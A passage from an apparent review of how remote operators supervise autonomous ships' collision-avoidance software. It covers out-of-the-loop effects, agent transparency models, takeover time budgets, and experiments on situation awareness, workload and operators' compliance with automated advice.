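Suppose the container ship's software has steered without trouble for five hours. The operator comes to expect this to continue and checks the radar less often. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) cites studies in which people looked at the underlying data less when automation handled a task than when they did it themselves. The operator also has no decisions to make, and so no reason to work out where each ship will be in ten minutes. As a result, the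 mental picture Bainbridge described goes out of date.

If a fault in the steering gear slowly pulls the ship to port, the autopilot corrects for it by adding a little starboard rudder every few minutes, so the ship's track on the chart stays straight. The rudder angle would reveal the problem, but the operator has no reason to look at it. Eventually the rudder reaches its limit, the ship swings off course and an alarm sounds. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a failure in this way until it is too late to control. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine. The pilot was unaware of the problem, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

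After the alarm, the operator has to find out what happened, choose a response and steer, despite having outdated information and being out of practice. Slides from a 2021 National Academies workshop link the type of error to the level of awareness lost. People who lose level 1 awareness do not notice the failure, while those who lose only level 2 notice it but intervene wrongly, too late or not at all.

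Other duties seem to make the problem worse. Gouraud and colleagues describe a flight simulation experiment by Parasuraman's team in which people detected over 70% of engine faults when they did the monitoring themselves. When automation took over the monitoring and they also had to track a target and manage fuel, they detected far fewer of the faults that the automation missed. People who only supervised the automation showed no such drop. If this holds ashore, an operator with six ships could fall out of the loop on all of them, while a colleague with one ship and the same display would not.

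Each of these steps is plausible, and laboratory evidence supports several, but how much each contributes is less clear. Gouraud and colleagues note that the out-of-the-loop problem is still hard to quantify after decades of research.

### Missing feedback or passive watching

In an influential experiment, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, software that applies rules taken from specialists. When the system failed, people with poor situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris considered whether automation might lower awareness by making people less vigilant, changing the feedback they get, or having them passively receive answers instead of working them out. Their results pointed to passivity as the most likely cause.

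A more transparent display can restore missing feedback, but it leaves the operator just as passive, so it may not fully solve the problem. An operator who reads "turning 30 degrees right to give way" gets the answer without working it out, and may not remember it five minutes later.

Kaber and Endsley therefore proposed a different remedy, dividing the work so that the person keeps part of the decision. They arranged the possible divisions into ten levels, from manual control to full automation. On the container ship, the software might propose two safe turns and wait for the operator to choose one. Jamieson and Skraaning, who have run experiments with nuclear plant operators, are unconvinced by such levels in general and call them abstractions "suffering a crisis of confidence".

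An experiment could separate the two explanations, missing feedback and passivity, by varying both at once. Some operators would choose the manoeuvre and others would only watch, and half of each group would see the software's reasons. Watchers who see the reasons should perform nearly as well as those who choose if missing feedback is the main problem, but should still lag behind if passivity is.

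Experimenters also need to be clear about what they are making transparent. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, point out that researchers use the word in two nearly opposite ways. Some call a system transparent when people can see through it. A sharp video feed with almost no delay, for example, lets an operator steer as if there were no equipment in between. Others call a system transparent when people can see into it, because the display shows how the software works. An operator could have either kind of transparency without the other, since the first addresses distance from the ship and the second addresses the software's hidden reasoning.

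### The SAT model

The best-known theory of what operators should see of the software's workings is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014) presents the model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues developed at the US Army Research Laboratory for people who work with military robots. An "agent" here is software or a robot that acts with some independence. The model sorts this information into three levels, which the table applies to the crossing encounter.

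| SAT level | What the operator learns | What the display might say | What the operator must do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the software is doing and intends to do | "Giving way. Turning 30 degrees to starboard now." | Wait for the turn to show up in the ship's heading |
| 2 | Why, and within what limits | "Ship crossing from starboard. Turning is quicker than slowing down. Clear water to starboard." | Work out which ship prompted the turn and whether there is room for it |
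| 3 | What should happen next, and how certain that is | "Passing 1.5 miles from the other ship in 13 minutes. Likely range 1.3 to 1.7 miles." | Estimate the new CPA and TCPA |

The range in the last row assumes that the other ship's tracked course could be wrong by five degrees either way. Chen and colleagues suggest giving a range instead of a numerical probability, because people often misread probabilities.

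Chen and colleagues based the SAT levels partly on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, which describe what a person knows about the whole situation. The SAT levels instead describe what the display discloses about the software, so an operator could read everything in the table and still miss a second ship coming up from behind. The SAT levels also do not have to build on one another. When time is short, Chen and colleagues think the planned action and its expected outcome may be enough, without the reason.

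The model's main prediction is that operators who see the software's reasoning and projections will understand the situation better and make better decisions about when to intervene. Researchers can test the first part with SAGAT questions about what the ship will do next and how close it will pass to the other ship. But if the display already gives that distance as 1.5 miles, a correct answer may show only that the operator read it. A harder test would ask about something the display leaves out, such as whether another vessel is in the way of the turn. An even better test would have the planner make some mistakes and count how often operators stopped it.

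Chen and colleagues also predict that transparency can reduce trust. If the display shows that a track depends on one weak radar echo, the operator should trust the resulting plan less.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes a model by Lyons, earlier than the SAT model, in which the operator should also know how a robot senses its surroundings. That would matter at sea, since an operator who knows that a track comes mainly from a camera has reason to doubt it in fog. Lyons also wanted the robot to show operators what it had detected about them, such as signs of tiredness.

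### Two predictions about workload

In theory, showing the reasons for a ship's actions could make the operator's job either easier or harder. If the container ship turns without explanation, an operator who wants to check the turn has to find the ship that prompted it, apply the COLREGs and look for alternatives. Displaying the reason saves that effort, but the operator then has to read the display. Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise with the amount of information, although they think designers can offset part of the increase by having the software calculate projections and by combining the information in one picture.

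A rough formula shows what the outcome depends on:

$$\Delta W = c_{\text{read}} - p\,c_{\text{rebuild}}$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the change in workload per manoeuvre when the display gives reasons, $c_{\text{read}}$ is the effort of reading a reason, $c_{\text{rebuild}}$ is the effort of working it out, and $p$ is the share of manoeuvres whose reasons the operator would otherwise try to work out. Suppose we measure effort in time, and reading a reason takes 10 seconds while working it out takes 40. Displaying reasons then saves an average of 10 seconds per manoeuvre for an operator who would have investigated half of them, but adds an average of 6 seconds for one who would have investigated only one in ten.

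So the same display could reduce a careful operator's workload but increase a complacent operator's. The extra work might be good, because the complacent operator would start checking the software.

The formula also assumes that operators who can read information no longer reconstruct it themselves, but they may still do so. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's too. Kaber and Endsley found something similar when 30 students had to clear moving boxes from a screen. The students cleared fewer boxes when both they and the computer generated strategies than when only the students generated them and the computer just helped carry them out.

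If hidden reasoning is the greater burden, operators who see the reasons should report less workload and judge manoeuvres faster, without making more mistakes. The advantage should grow in crowded waters, where there is more to work out. If reading the explanations is the greater burden, workload should rise with the amount of text, even in simple encounters, and operators should take longer to respond. Finding no difference would be hard to interpret, because the two burdens could cancel out or the operators might have ignored the explanations. Eye tracking would help distinguish these possibilities.

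Van de Merwe and colleagues raise the possibility of a "free lunch", in which transparency eases the automation conundrum without giving up the benefits of automation. Workload rose in only two of the 17 experiments they reviewed, which is encouraging but does not show which of the two drawbacks was involved.

### A takeover time budget

The theories matter most when the operator is short of time. Suppose the container ship and another ship are 6 nautical miles apart and approaching head-on, each making 12 knots. They close at 24 knots, so they will meet in 15 minutes. Under the COLREGs both should turn to starboard, but the container ship's software has found no acceptable manoeuvre and alerts the operator. To be safe, the operator assumes the other ship will keep its course and speed.

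The manoeuvre takes up a large part of the 15 minutes. At 12 knots, a 30-degree turn carries the ship away from its original track at 6 knots, so it takes five minutes to move half a mile to the side. If the ship needs another minute to swing onto its new course, the turn has to begin six minutes before the meeting.

Orientation, the time the operator needs to understand the situation, depends on the information in the alarm. Suppose the operator needs two minutes to take in the traffic and then has to find out why the software did not turn the ship. The reason might be shallow water to starboard, a small boat in the way, a disagreement between sensors or a steering fault. If each possibility takes a minute to check, the operator has one check to make when the alarm message mentions the small boat, but could have four when the message is only "operator required". All the times in the next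 table are assumptions for illustration, except the 15 minutes, which follow from the speeds and the distance.

| Step | Reason shown | Reason missing |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm: the operator notices it and leaves another ship | 1 min | 1 min |
| Orientation | 3 min | 6 min |
| Decision | 1 min | 1 min |
| Link delay, both ways | 4 s | 4 s |
| Manoeuvre | 6 min | 6 min |
| **Total** | **11 min 4 s** | **14 min 4 s** |
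| **Left over from 15 minutes** | **3 min 56 s** | **56 s** |

In this case the missing reason uses up most of the margin but does not cause a collision. If the other ship makes 20 knots instead, the two ships meet after 11 minutes and 15 seconds, while the manoeuvre takes as long as before. The operator has 11 seconds to spare if the screen shows the reason. Without it, the turn comes almost three minutes late, and the ships pass about 400 metres apart instead of half a mile. An experiment with generous time limits could therefore find that explanations make no difference to safety, while one with tighter limits could find a large difference.

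The other causes of poor awareness affect different rows. Extra ships lengthen the alarm step because the operator is more likely to be busy. They probably lengthen orientation too. Distance adds only a tiny link delay here, but poor video could make each check take much longer.

Designers have a formal version of this budget. Fjørtoft and Rødseth (2020), in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, compare two periods. The maximum response time, $T_{MR}$, runs from the software's warning until the operator can give the correct response. The response deadline, $T_{DL}$, is the shortest time between the software detecting a potential problem and having to start a fallback, such as stopping and waiting. The operator can be relied on only if

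$$T_{MR} < T_{DL}$$

If the fallback in the 12-knot encounter also needs six minutes, the deadline is nine minutes. The operator needs about five minutes with the reason and eight without it. Fjørtoft and Rødseth suggest allowing up to two more minutes for a remote operator who is busy with other tasks, and up to ten for one who is elsewhere and possibly asleep. They call these values indicative and base them on experience with conventional ships. The sleeping operator could miss the deadline. Experts surveyed by Wróbel and colleagues gave estimates of several minutes, which leave less margin. Christensen and colleagues report that experts in the same survey also estimated the time available in a hazardous situation at several minutes, so there may be no margin.

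Measured takeover times need careful interpretation because the measurement can end at different points. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of research on self-driving cars, measures takeover time from the takeover request to the driver's first conscious input. By that measure, an operator who grabs the joystick after ten seconds has taken over, even if they need another five minutes to understand what is happening.

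Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, argues that whether operators need six seconds or six minutes to orient themselves depends on the situation and on how far out of the loop they are. Someone who has been busy with another ship is more likely to need minutes. To shorten this time, Porathe proposes an alarm screen that shows the type of encounter, the weather, a countdown to the software's own manoeuvre, the software's analysis and the alternatives the operator can select. As Porathe acknowledges, such a screen works only if the software has interpreted the situation correctly. When the software alerts the operator because it cannot identify what is ahead, it has no reliable analysis to show, and the operator has to start from the cameras and the radar.

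## Experiments that show operators more of the system's reasoning

Theory predicts that operators who can see the software's reasoning will understand the situation better, but not whether they will also have more work to do. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) tested both points with 34 nautical navigators. The navigators looked at traffic situations and tried to work out what an autonomous collision avoidance system was doing and why. The researchers varied how much of the system's reasoning the display showed. The navigators didn't have to steer over a slow data link or watch several ships, so the experiment separated the effect of hidden reasoning from the effects of distance and fleet size.

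### What the navigators saw

The team based the displays on its earlier list of what a supervisor needs to know. In *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023) organised that list using a standard model of how people process information, in which they take in data, analyse it, choose an action and carry it out. In a design paper from the same year, van de Merwe and colleagues drew the resulting layers on a radar picture in which another ship approaches head-on.

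| Layer | What it adds to the radar picture |
|---|---|
| Decision | The planned track for the next three steps of six minutes each, the letters "GW" for give way, and the current and next actions, including speed |
| Analysis | The ship on a collision course in red, another ship that affects the manoeuvre in orange, labels for the type of encounter and vessel, an indicator of where the ship is free to manoeuvre, and tables of the details behind these judgements |
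| Input data | A green circle and an identifier on every ship the system has detected, a first classification of each, and the state of the sensors |

With the decision layer alone, a navigator can see that the ship is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard to give way, but has to work out which ship prompted the turn. The analysis layer marks that ship in red. The input layer lets the navigator check whether the system has detected everything else on the radar. In the design paper, each layer is added to the previous ones. The experiment's four levels of transparency varied both the amount and the type of this information.

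A navy-certified navigator with five years' experience built 70 traffic situations in a desktop simulator, including crossing, head-on and overtaking encounters and some with no risk of collision. Two other navigators then spent a day and a half describing what they thought was happening in the situations and rating how realistic they were. The experiment used 16 situations at two levels of complexity.

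The experiment's designers called a situation complex only if an obstacle such as a buoy ruled out some manoeuvres, and simple if the ship could turn in any direction. To keep the situations comparable, they never put the ship in direct conflict with more than one other vessel. They also left out grounding, bad weather and technical failures.

### Better awareness, slower reading

Van de Merwe and colleagues found that situation awareness rose with transparency but mental workload did not. However, navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display included its reasoning. Complex situations lowered awareness, raised workload and slowed comprehension regardless of transparency, except that greater transparency cancelled the effect of complexity on level 2 awareness (understanding).

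For example, when there is a buoy to starboard, a navigator who sees only the planned turn has to notice the buoy and work out whether it explains why the turn is so small. The analysis layer marks the blocked directions, so the navigator can see the reason directly. The researchers defined complexity as this kind of restriction, so the display had a good chance of offsetting it. An indicator of free water would not resolve other complications, such as fog or three ships whose crews all expect each other to give way.

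The level 2 questions were about the system's reasoning, which the fuller displays included, so the gain at that level does not show that the navigators would have noticed something the displays left out.

The longer comprehension times suggest that reasons take effort to read. Perhaps this effort did not show up as workload because the display saved the navigators as much effort elsewhere, or because they spread the work over a longer time. Someone who spends 40 seconds on a picture instead of 30 may not feel busier if nobody is waiting, but the same ten seconds would add to the time pressure if a collision were a few minutes away. The summary of van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, lists effects on awareness and task performance but not on workload, which leaves out the slower comprehension.

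This may be consistent with the takeover budget worked out earlier, in which an alarm that included its reason saved the operator three minutes of orientation. That saving depends on the operator having to find the reason anyway. In the experiment, the navigators were timed until they understood what the system would do, and they could often understand that without knowing why. Reasons may therefore slow down an operator who only needs to know the plan, but speed up one who has to find out why the software has no plan. The experiment tested only the first case, and van de Merwe and colleagues advise developers to be careful with time-critical uses.

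The result supports the claim that hidden reasoning lowers supervisors' awareness, but not the claim that it raises their workload.

### Robots, reactors and drones

Before the ship experiment, van de Merwe and colleagues had reviewed 17 experiments, about half of them military and none from shipping. Nine measured situation awareness. Some found that it improved with transparency and others found no effect, but none found that it got worse.

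The benefits depended on the participants' job. When people had to judge a proposal, such as a diversion for an airliner, those who saw more of the system's reasoning tended to be better at accepting good proposals and rejecting bad ones, with no increase in workload. People who supervised automation and intervened when necessary also tended to do better. For people who only monitored, the results were unclear, partly because few of those experiments measured performance. A ship's supervisor may do all three jobs in one watch but will probably spend most of it monitoring.

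Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other laypeople in place of experts, so the ship experiment, which tested 34 navigators, is better than most in this respect. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176, and only five experiments measured awareness, workload and performance together. In one experiment, awareness improved when measured with SAGAT but not with the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), in which people rate their own awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that SART may measure confidence more than awareness. They could not calculate an average effect across the 17 experiments because some papers reported almost no statistics.

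One of the clearest positive results comes from a study of military robots. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had participants direct several unmanned vehicles with the help of a software agent, which recommended a first-choice plan and a backup for each mission. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of the eight, the agent's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent, so a participant who always accepted it would have been right in only five.

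Performance rose with transparency, while workload and response time did not. The lack of added delay is consistent with the distinction between knowing a plan and judging it, since people who have to choose between two plans need reasons and must work them out if the display doesn't provide them. Trust also rose, although the agent was wrong equally often at every level of transparency. This would be a bad sign if the participants hadn't also made better decisions. Ship supervisors, whose software would rarely be wrong, would have much less practice at catching errors than these participants.

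*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. In two of them, separate automatic devices controlled individual parts of the plant. The researchers displayed each device's activity next to the component it controlled, and added dedicated displays and spoken messages. According to the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, the crews found their tasks less complex, responded faster to disturbances and detected more deviations. Their self-rated awareness improved in only one of the two experiments, in which messages explained what equipment had failed and why.

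In the remaining experiment, a single program started up the cold plant by following the procedures itself. Two extra displays showed the crews which step the program had reached, any alerts, and its past and current activities. The crews' awareness and workload did not change, but they detected fewer deviations and made fewer checks. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that the benefits of transparency may not extend to software that acts as an agent.

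This result is discouraging because an autonomous ship is more like the start-up program than like a device that controls one valve. But it is hard to interpret because the researchers changed both how much the automation did and where the information about it appeared. In the review, van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews could not keep up with both the plant and the automation, and that the separate displays drew their attention away. The ship experiment gives this explanation some support, because its software also handled a whole task but showed much of its reasoning on the radar picture, and awareness improved. A direct test would put the start-up program's reasons on the main plant displays and see whether the benefit returned.

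Workload did rise in an experiment reported in *Trust Exercises and Automation Transparency* (Bond, Glenister and colleagues, 2021). The 45 participants played a fishing game modelled on the job of a tactical coordinator in a naval patrol aircraft, giving spoken orders to two drones while three others reported on the fish. Each participant played at one of three levels of transparency. If a drone could not drop its line, participants at the lowest level learned only that there was an error, those at the middle level that it was a deployment error, and those at the highest level that the drone had run out of the right bait.

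Participants at the highest level of transparency reported more workload than those at the lowest, particularly mental demand and time pressure. Transparency level accounted for about 18% of the variation in overall workload scores. The levels did not differ significantly in fishing performance or in awareness, which the researchers tested with SAGAT questions. With about 15 people at each level, though, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly one standard deviation or more, so it could have missed a moderate gain in awareness.

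Bond and colleagues think the extra workload came from a constant stream of long spoken messages, which made participants wait for a gap before they could give an order. They also suspect that the game was too hard for people without training. The results are a poor guide to visual displays, because a navigator can glance past a label on a chart but cannot skim speech. They are still a reason for caution about spoken explanations, especially for operators who also have to answer the radio.

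Another result from the same experiment fits the theory that passivity is the problem. Participants who composed their own commands for the drones fished more accurately than those who learned set phrases. The researchers suggest that writing the commands made people think about how the drones worked. The comparison is somewhat less reliable because technical faults had removed six people from the group that wrote its own commands.

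### Later experiments with ships

Two more recent experiments with ships had mixed results. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025) ran simulator trials with nautical students and licensed navigators. The displays had layers that used labels, diagrams and simulations to show different aspects of the operation, and the researchers measured awareness with SAGAT. Participants preferred the layers that helped them project what would happen next. But the layers did not improve awareness at all three levels, and the researchers observed a tendency towards passive decision-making.

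This result fits Endsley and Kiris's argument that people who receive an answer stop working it out themselves. It also makes users' preferences a risky basis for design. A navigator may like a simulation of the next ten minutes because it saves thinking, but some of that thinking may be needed to keep a supervisor aware of the situation.

Jose and colleagues tried a different kind of explanation, which compares the software's manoeuvre with one a navigator might have expected. Four experienced deck officers watched recordings of four simulated encounters, which they could pause and rewind, and accepted or declined each proposed manoeuvre. In a questionnaire, they rated the comparisons as useful for understanding the software but were less certain that they had enough information to make a decision. The researchers inferred from the answers about reaction speed that the explanations added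 to the officers' workload.

The officers' comments suggest that this depends on the encounter. One paid little attention to the explanations in the first and simplest case, because the planned track was clear enough. Another thought explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. All four officers had explanations throughout, so the study cannot show whether they would have decided differently or faster without them.

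The encounter with two ships approaching head-on is the most informative. Three of the four officers declined the software's manoeuvre because they wanted to contact the other ships and agree on an alternative that broke a COLREG rule. They may have fully understood the plan. A better explanation would not have changed their minds, because they wanted to do something the planner could not do.

### From a single picture to a whole watch

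The 34 navigators' only task was to interpret the display, but a supervisor ashore who is five hours into a quiet watch may not be looking at it. Since the out-of-the-loop problem begins with declining attention, an experiment that directs people's attention to the display can show how well it informs someone who reads it, but not how often a supervisor would read it.

The traffic situations also contained no technical failures, so the navigators did not have to catch errors like those a faulty sensor might cause. Better awareness should help navigators catch such errors, and the results from Mercado and colleagues suggest that transparency can help people reject bad plans. However, their participants knew that every mission required a decision. In a closer test for ships, navigators would supervise until their attention drifted and then receive one bad plan without warning. Researchers would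 compare how many navigators stopped the plan in time with and without the software's reasons.

*Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025), a review of twelve articles, distinguishes transparency from oversight. Transparency helps supervisors understand a system, but oversight also requires the authority and ability to intervene. One article in the review reports that people in automated cars need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they can take over. An operator ashore could fully understand a dangerous turn and still lack the time, controls or permission to stop it. The measures in the 34-navigator experiment would not detect this problem.

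### Whether the reasons are the real ones

In the 34-navigator experiment, the researchers prepared both the traffic and the system's reasons. A working planner has to generate its own explanations, and these may not be faithful, meaning that they may not match what determined its choice. An unfaithful explanation could be worse than none, because it gives the operator a clear but false account and less reason to check.

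Jose and colleagues reduce this risk by taking their explanations from the planner's own scores. Their planner adds up seven costs for each possible manoeuvre. Once it has chosen a manoeuvre $\tau^*$, a separate program compares it with an alternative $\tau'$ and finds the cost $f$ on which the chosen manoeuvre has the greatest advantage:

$$f_{\text{exp}} = \arg\max_{f}\,\bigl[f(\tau') - f(\tau^*)\bigr]$$

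The program then translates this cost into terms navigators use, such as a passing distance or a COLREG rule number, and inserts them into a prepared sentence.

In the crossing encounter described earlier, the container ship might turn 30 degrees to starboard, behind the other ship, or 30 degrees to port, across its bow. Suppose the planner gives the two turns these scores, which are invented and leave out the costs that play no part here:

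| Cost | Turn to starboard | Turn to port | Advantage of starboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| COLREGs | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Change of course | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **4** | **11** | **7** |

The two turns differ most in collision risk, so the operator would read that the starboard turn leaves 1.5 miles between the ships instead of about 0.85. This is true and comes from the planner's own calculation, but it is only part of the reason. If the collision risks were equal, the starboard turn would still score three points better because of the COLREGs. An operator told only about distance might expect the software to switch to port if the other ship slowed down, and would be surprised when it did not.

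Engineers can test without operators whether an explanation matches the planner's reasoning. They change the factor named in the explanation, run the planner again and see whether its choice changes as the explanation implies. They could repeat this test across thousands of encounters if the planner scores a limited set of options. If the planner is a neural network, they would also have to check the method used to estimate its reasons.

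A faithful explanation does not help when the planner's data are wrong, as with the missed kayak described earlier. Jose and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their planner perfect knowledge of the other vessels' positions. On a real ship, operators would need to see the input layer as well as the reasons, although this would give them even more to read.

### Adapting explanations to the operator

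One response to the extra time that explanations take is to show them only when they are likely to help. The simplest way is to let operators ask for them. The four officers disagreed about when explanations should appear, which Jose and colleagues took to mean that explanations on request might work better. Three of the four also wanted to choose which alternative the software compared with its plan. Bond and colleagues suggest either keeping transparency low or letting users set the level. However, operators have to suspect that something is wrong before they ask, and a supervisor who is out of the loop may not suspect it.

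Zhang and colleagues propose adaptive transparency, in which the system estimates the operator's state in real time and adjusts what it explains and when. The estimate could use brain signals and other measures of workload. In the crossing encounter, an operator with nothing else to do might see the full reasoning as soon as the software planned the turn. One dealing with an engine alarm might see only the planned turn and the time left before it, and could open the reasons later.

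This would address the time problem if it worked, but Zhang and colleagues derive the idea from their literature review, not from trials with operators. It depends on an accurate estimate of the operator's state, and physiological signals are ambiguous. The system might classify a drowsy operator as relaxed and show more text when an alarm would be more useful. Even an accurate estimate could lead to the wrong choice. An overloaded operator would see fewer reasons, possibly just when they needed them to spot a bad plan. Operators might also find a changing display harder to scan, because a missing warning could mean either that there was no danger or that the system had hidden the warning.

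To find out whether adaptation is worth these risks, researchers would have to compare it with permanent explanations and explanations on request, using the same encounters and including some bad plans. They should also compare it with a simpler rule, such as showing reasons whenever more than one other ship is involved or an obstacle limits the available manoeuvres. The officers' comments and the level 2 result both suggest that reasons are most useful in situations like these, which the software could identify from the traffic without guessing the operator's state of mind.

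## Experiments on whether people follow a system's advice

An operator who understands why the software proposes a turn still has to decide whether to allow it. A common argument for transparency is that operators will not use a system whose reasoning they cannot see. For *Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships*, researchers showed navigators suggested routes for avoiding collisions and asked how trustworthy the system was. They concluded that a plan for transparency would help build trust in autonomous ships. The argument holds only if hidden reasoning lowers trust and people with little trust reject good advice. Experimenters can test both assumptions by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and recording whether they follow it.

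### Trust ratings and behaviour

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior, so one can occur without the other. An operator might distrust the planner but accept a turn it proposes because three other ships need attention. Another might trust the planner completely and still take over to keep in practice.

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed experiments that measured both people's trust in automation and their use of it. The correlation across people was low on average, so those who reported more trust did not necessarily depend on the automation more. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as use. A company that installed a more reliable planner and then surveyed its operators about their trust in it could therefore overestimate how much their behaviour had changed.

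Professionals show a similar gap between trust and use. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 military aviators on a simulation with several simultaneous tasks, parts of which they could hand to automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. Neither the aviators' general tendency to trust technology nor their trust in this automation predicted how much they used it. They were more likely to follow a prompt to use it when their workload was high. The study was small and could have missed a modest effect of trust. Its workload result suggests that, in a remote operation centre, an operator with six ships might accept more advice than one with a single ship, without trusting it any more.

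Researchers also distinguish compliance, which is acting when a system recommends it, from reliance in a narrow sense, which is taking no action when the system raises no alarm. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) found that false alarms and missed hazards in a simulated drone task had similar effects on trust but different effects on compliance and reliance, so a trust score alone would not have revealed the difference.

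### One hundred recommendations

Signal detection theory is one way to judge how operators actually respond to advice. Suppose a planner makes 100 recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong, and the operator accepts or rejects each one. For simplicity, assume that an operator who rejects wrong advice finds a good manoeuvre, and one who rejects right advice chooses a worse one.

| Operator | Wrong advice rejected (of 10) | Right advice rejected (of 90) | Good manoeuvres (of 100) | Sensitivity ($d'$) |
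|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 10 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Rejects mostly wrong advice | 8 | 4 | 94 | 2.5 |
| Rejects ten at random (average) | 1 | 9 | 82 | 0 |

Sensitivity is a measure of how well the operator tells wrong advice from right:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of wrong advice that the operator rejects, $F$ is the share of right advice that the operator rejects, and $z$ converts each share into a position on the normal curve. The third operator has $H = 0.8$ and $F = 0.044$, so their sensitivity is $0.84 - (-1.70)$, or about 2.5. The formula does not work for shares of exactly 0 or 1, but anyone who rejects right and wrong advice at the same rate is not distinguishing between them, so their sensitivity counts as zero. A separate measure, bias, describes a general tendency to accept or reject advice. The first two operators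 have zero sensitivity and opposite biases.

If a system's advice is right 90% of the time, an operator who rejects 10% of it at random will make fewer good manoeuvres than one who accepts it all. Yet the first operator looks perfectly calibrated, because their compliance rate matches the system's reliability. Such a match is therefore poor evidence of good judgement, and researchers need to know which recommendations the operator rejected.

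The comparison also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If rejecting right advice does 1 unit of harm and following wrong advice does 20, the total is 200 for the operator who accepts everything, 90 for the one who rejects everything, and 44 for the selective one. Rejecting everything then does less harm than accepting everything, although the operator has to steer by hand all day.

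### Advice on which way to turn

Christopher Wickens, Rebecca Pharmer, Benjamin Clegg and colleagues have studied compliance in a simplified ship simulation. *Nautical Collision Avoidance* (Wickens, Williams and colleagues, 2019) first examined how 87 participants balanced safety, efficiency and the rules of the road. *Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance* (Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2020) then introduced an aid that recommended a direction to turn and was sometimes wrong. In the paper's first experiment, the aid chose whichever turn left the ships farther apart. In the second, its calculation also included efficiency and the rules.

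In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), students followed the aid's advice 71% of the time, although it was right 87% of the time. The ships passed more than twice as far apart when students followed the advice. They followed 89% of recommendations to turn right and pass behind the other ship, as the rules they had learned required, but only 63% of recommendations to turn left. Their implicit understanding of the aid seems to have centred on this yes-or-no rule, which is easier to apply than a comparison of two predicted distances.

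The researchers then tried explaining the aid beforehand. They first reported this experiment in a 2021 conference paper, and it is the first of two in the 2025 paper. Seventy-two psychology students took part online, in sessions of about 45 minutes. In each of 40 scenarios, the aid gave its advice after 16 seconds, and the student had eight seconds to pause the scenario and choose a turn of 15 or 30 degrees to either side, or stay on course. A turn was necessary in 32 scenarios, and the aid recommended the wrong direction in four of them, which made its turn advice 87.5% reliable. The students knew that the aid was imperfect but not how often it was wrong. They also knew that it took distance, efficiency and the rules into account.

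When the advice to turn was correct, students followed it 72% of the time (82% for right turns and 61% for left turns). Pharmer and colleagues compare the 61% with 48% in the 2020 study and conclude that students were more willing to break a rule on the aid's advice once they knew the aid had taken the rule into account.

That is plausible, but the comparison is weak. The researchers did not randomly assign students to the old and new versions, and they changed the aid's formula as well as the instructions. They describe the earlier aid as weighing safety and efficiency but not the rules, which matches neither of the two aids in the 2020 study. The baseline is also uncertain, because the 2025 paper gives 48% in its results section but the 63% quoted above in its introduction, which would mean no improvement. The paper is also inconsistent about performance. Its results section reports that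 ships passed farther apart than in the earlier study, but its general discussion treats the distances as equivalent.

The four wrong recommendations are a better test of calibration. Students followed 68% of them, compared with 85% in 2020, which is an improvement if the errors in the two studies were similar. But they rejected 32% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.1, so they could barely tell the two apart. A student who accepted everything would have made the better turn in 28 of the 32 scenarios, whereas the average student did so in about 21 at most. Students who complied more also scored higher, unsurprisingly, because about eight of the nine turn recommendations that the average student rejected were right.

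The scoring also affects what counts as good advice. A left turn in front of the other ship could be "right" because it gave the best combined score, but the simulated ship did not react. At sea, the other ship's officer expects the container ship to pass behind, and may turn or slow down on that assumption. A professional navigator who refused the left turn might be showing good judgement, but the experiment would record the refusal as a failure to comply.

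### Confidence figures

Showing a confidence figure with each recommendation could help people choose which advice to check. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022) tested this with the same ship task in *When Transparency Fails*. The 2025 paper reanalyses their data as its second experiment, so the two analyses count as one result. The 56 participants were again psychology students. Turn advice was right in 24 of 32 scenarios (75%), and half the students saw a confidence figure with each recommendation.

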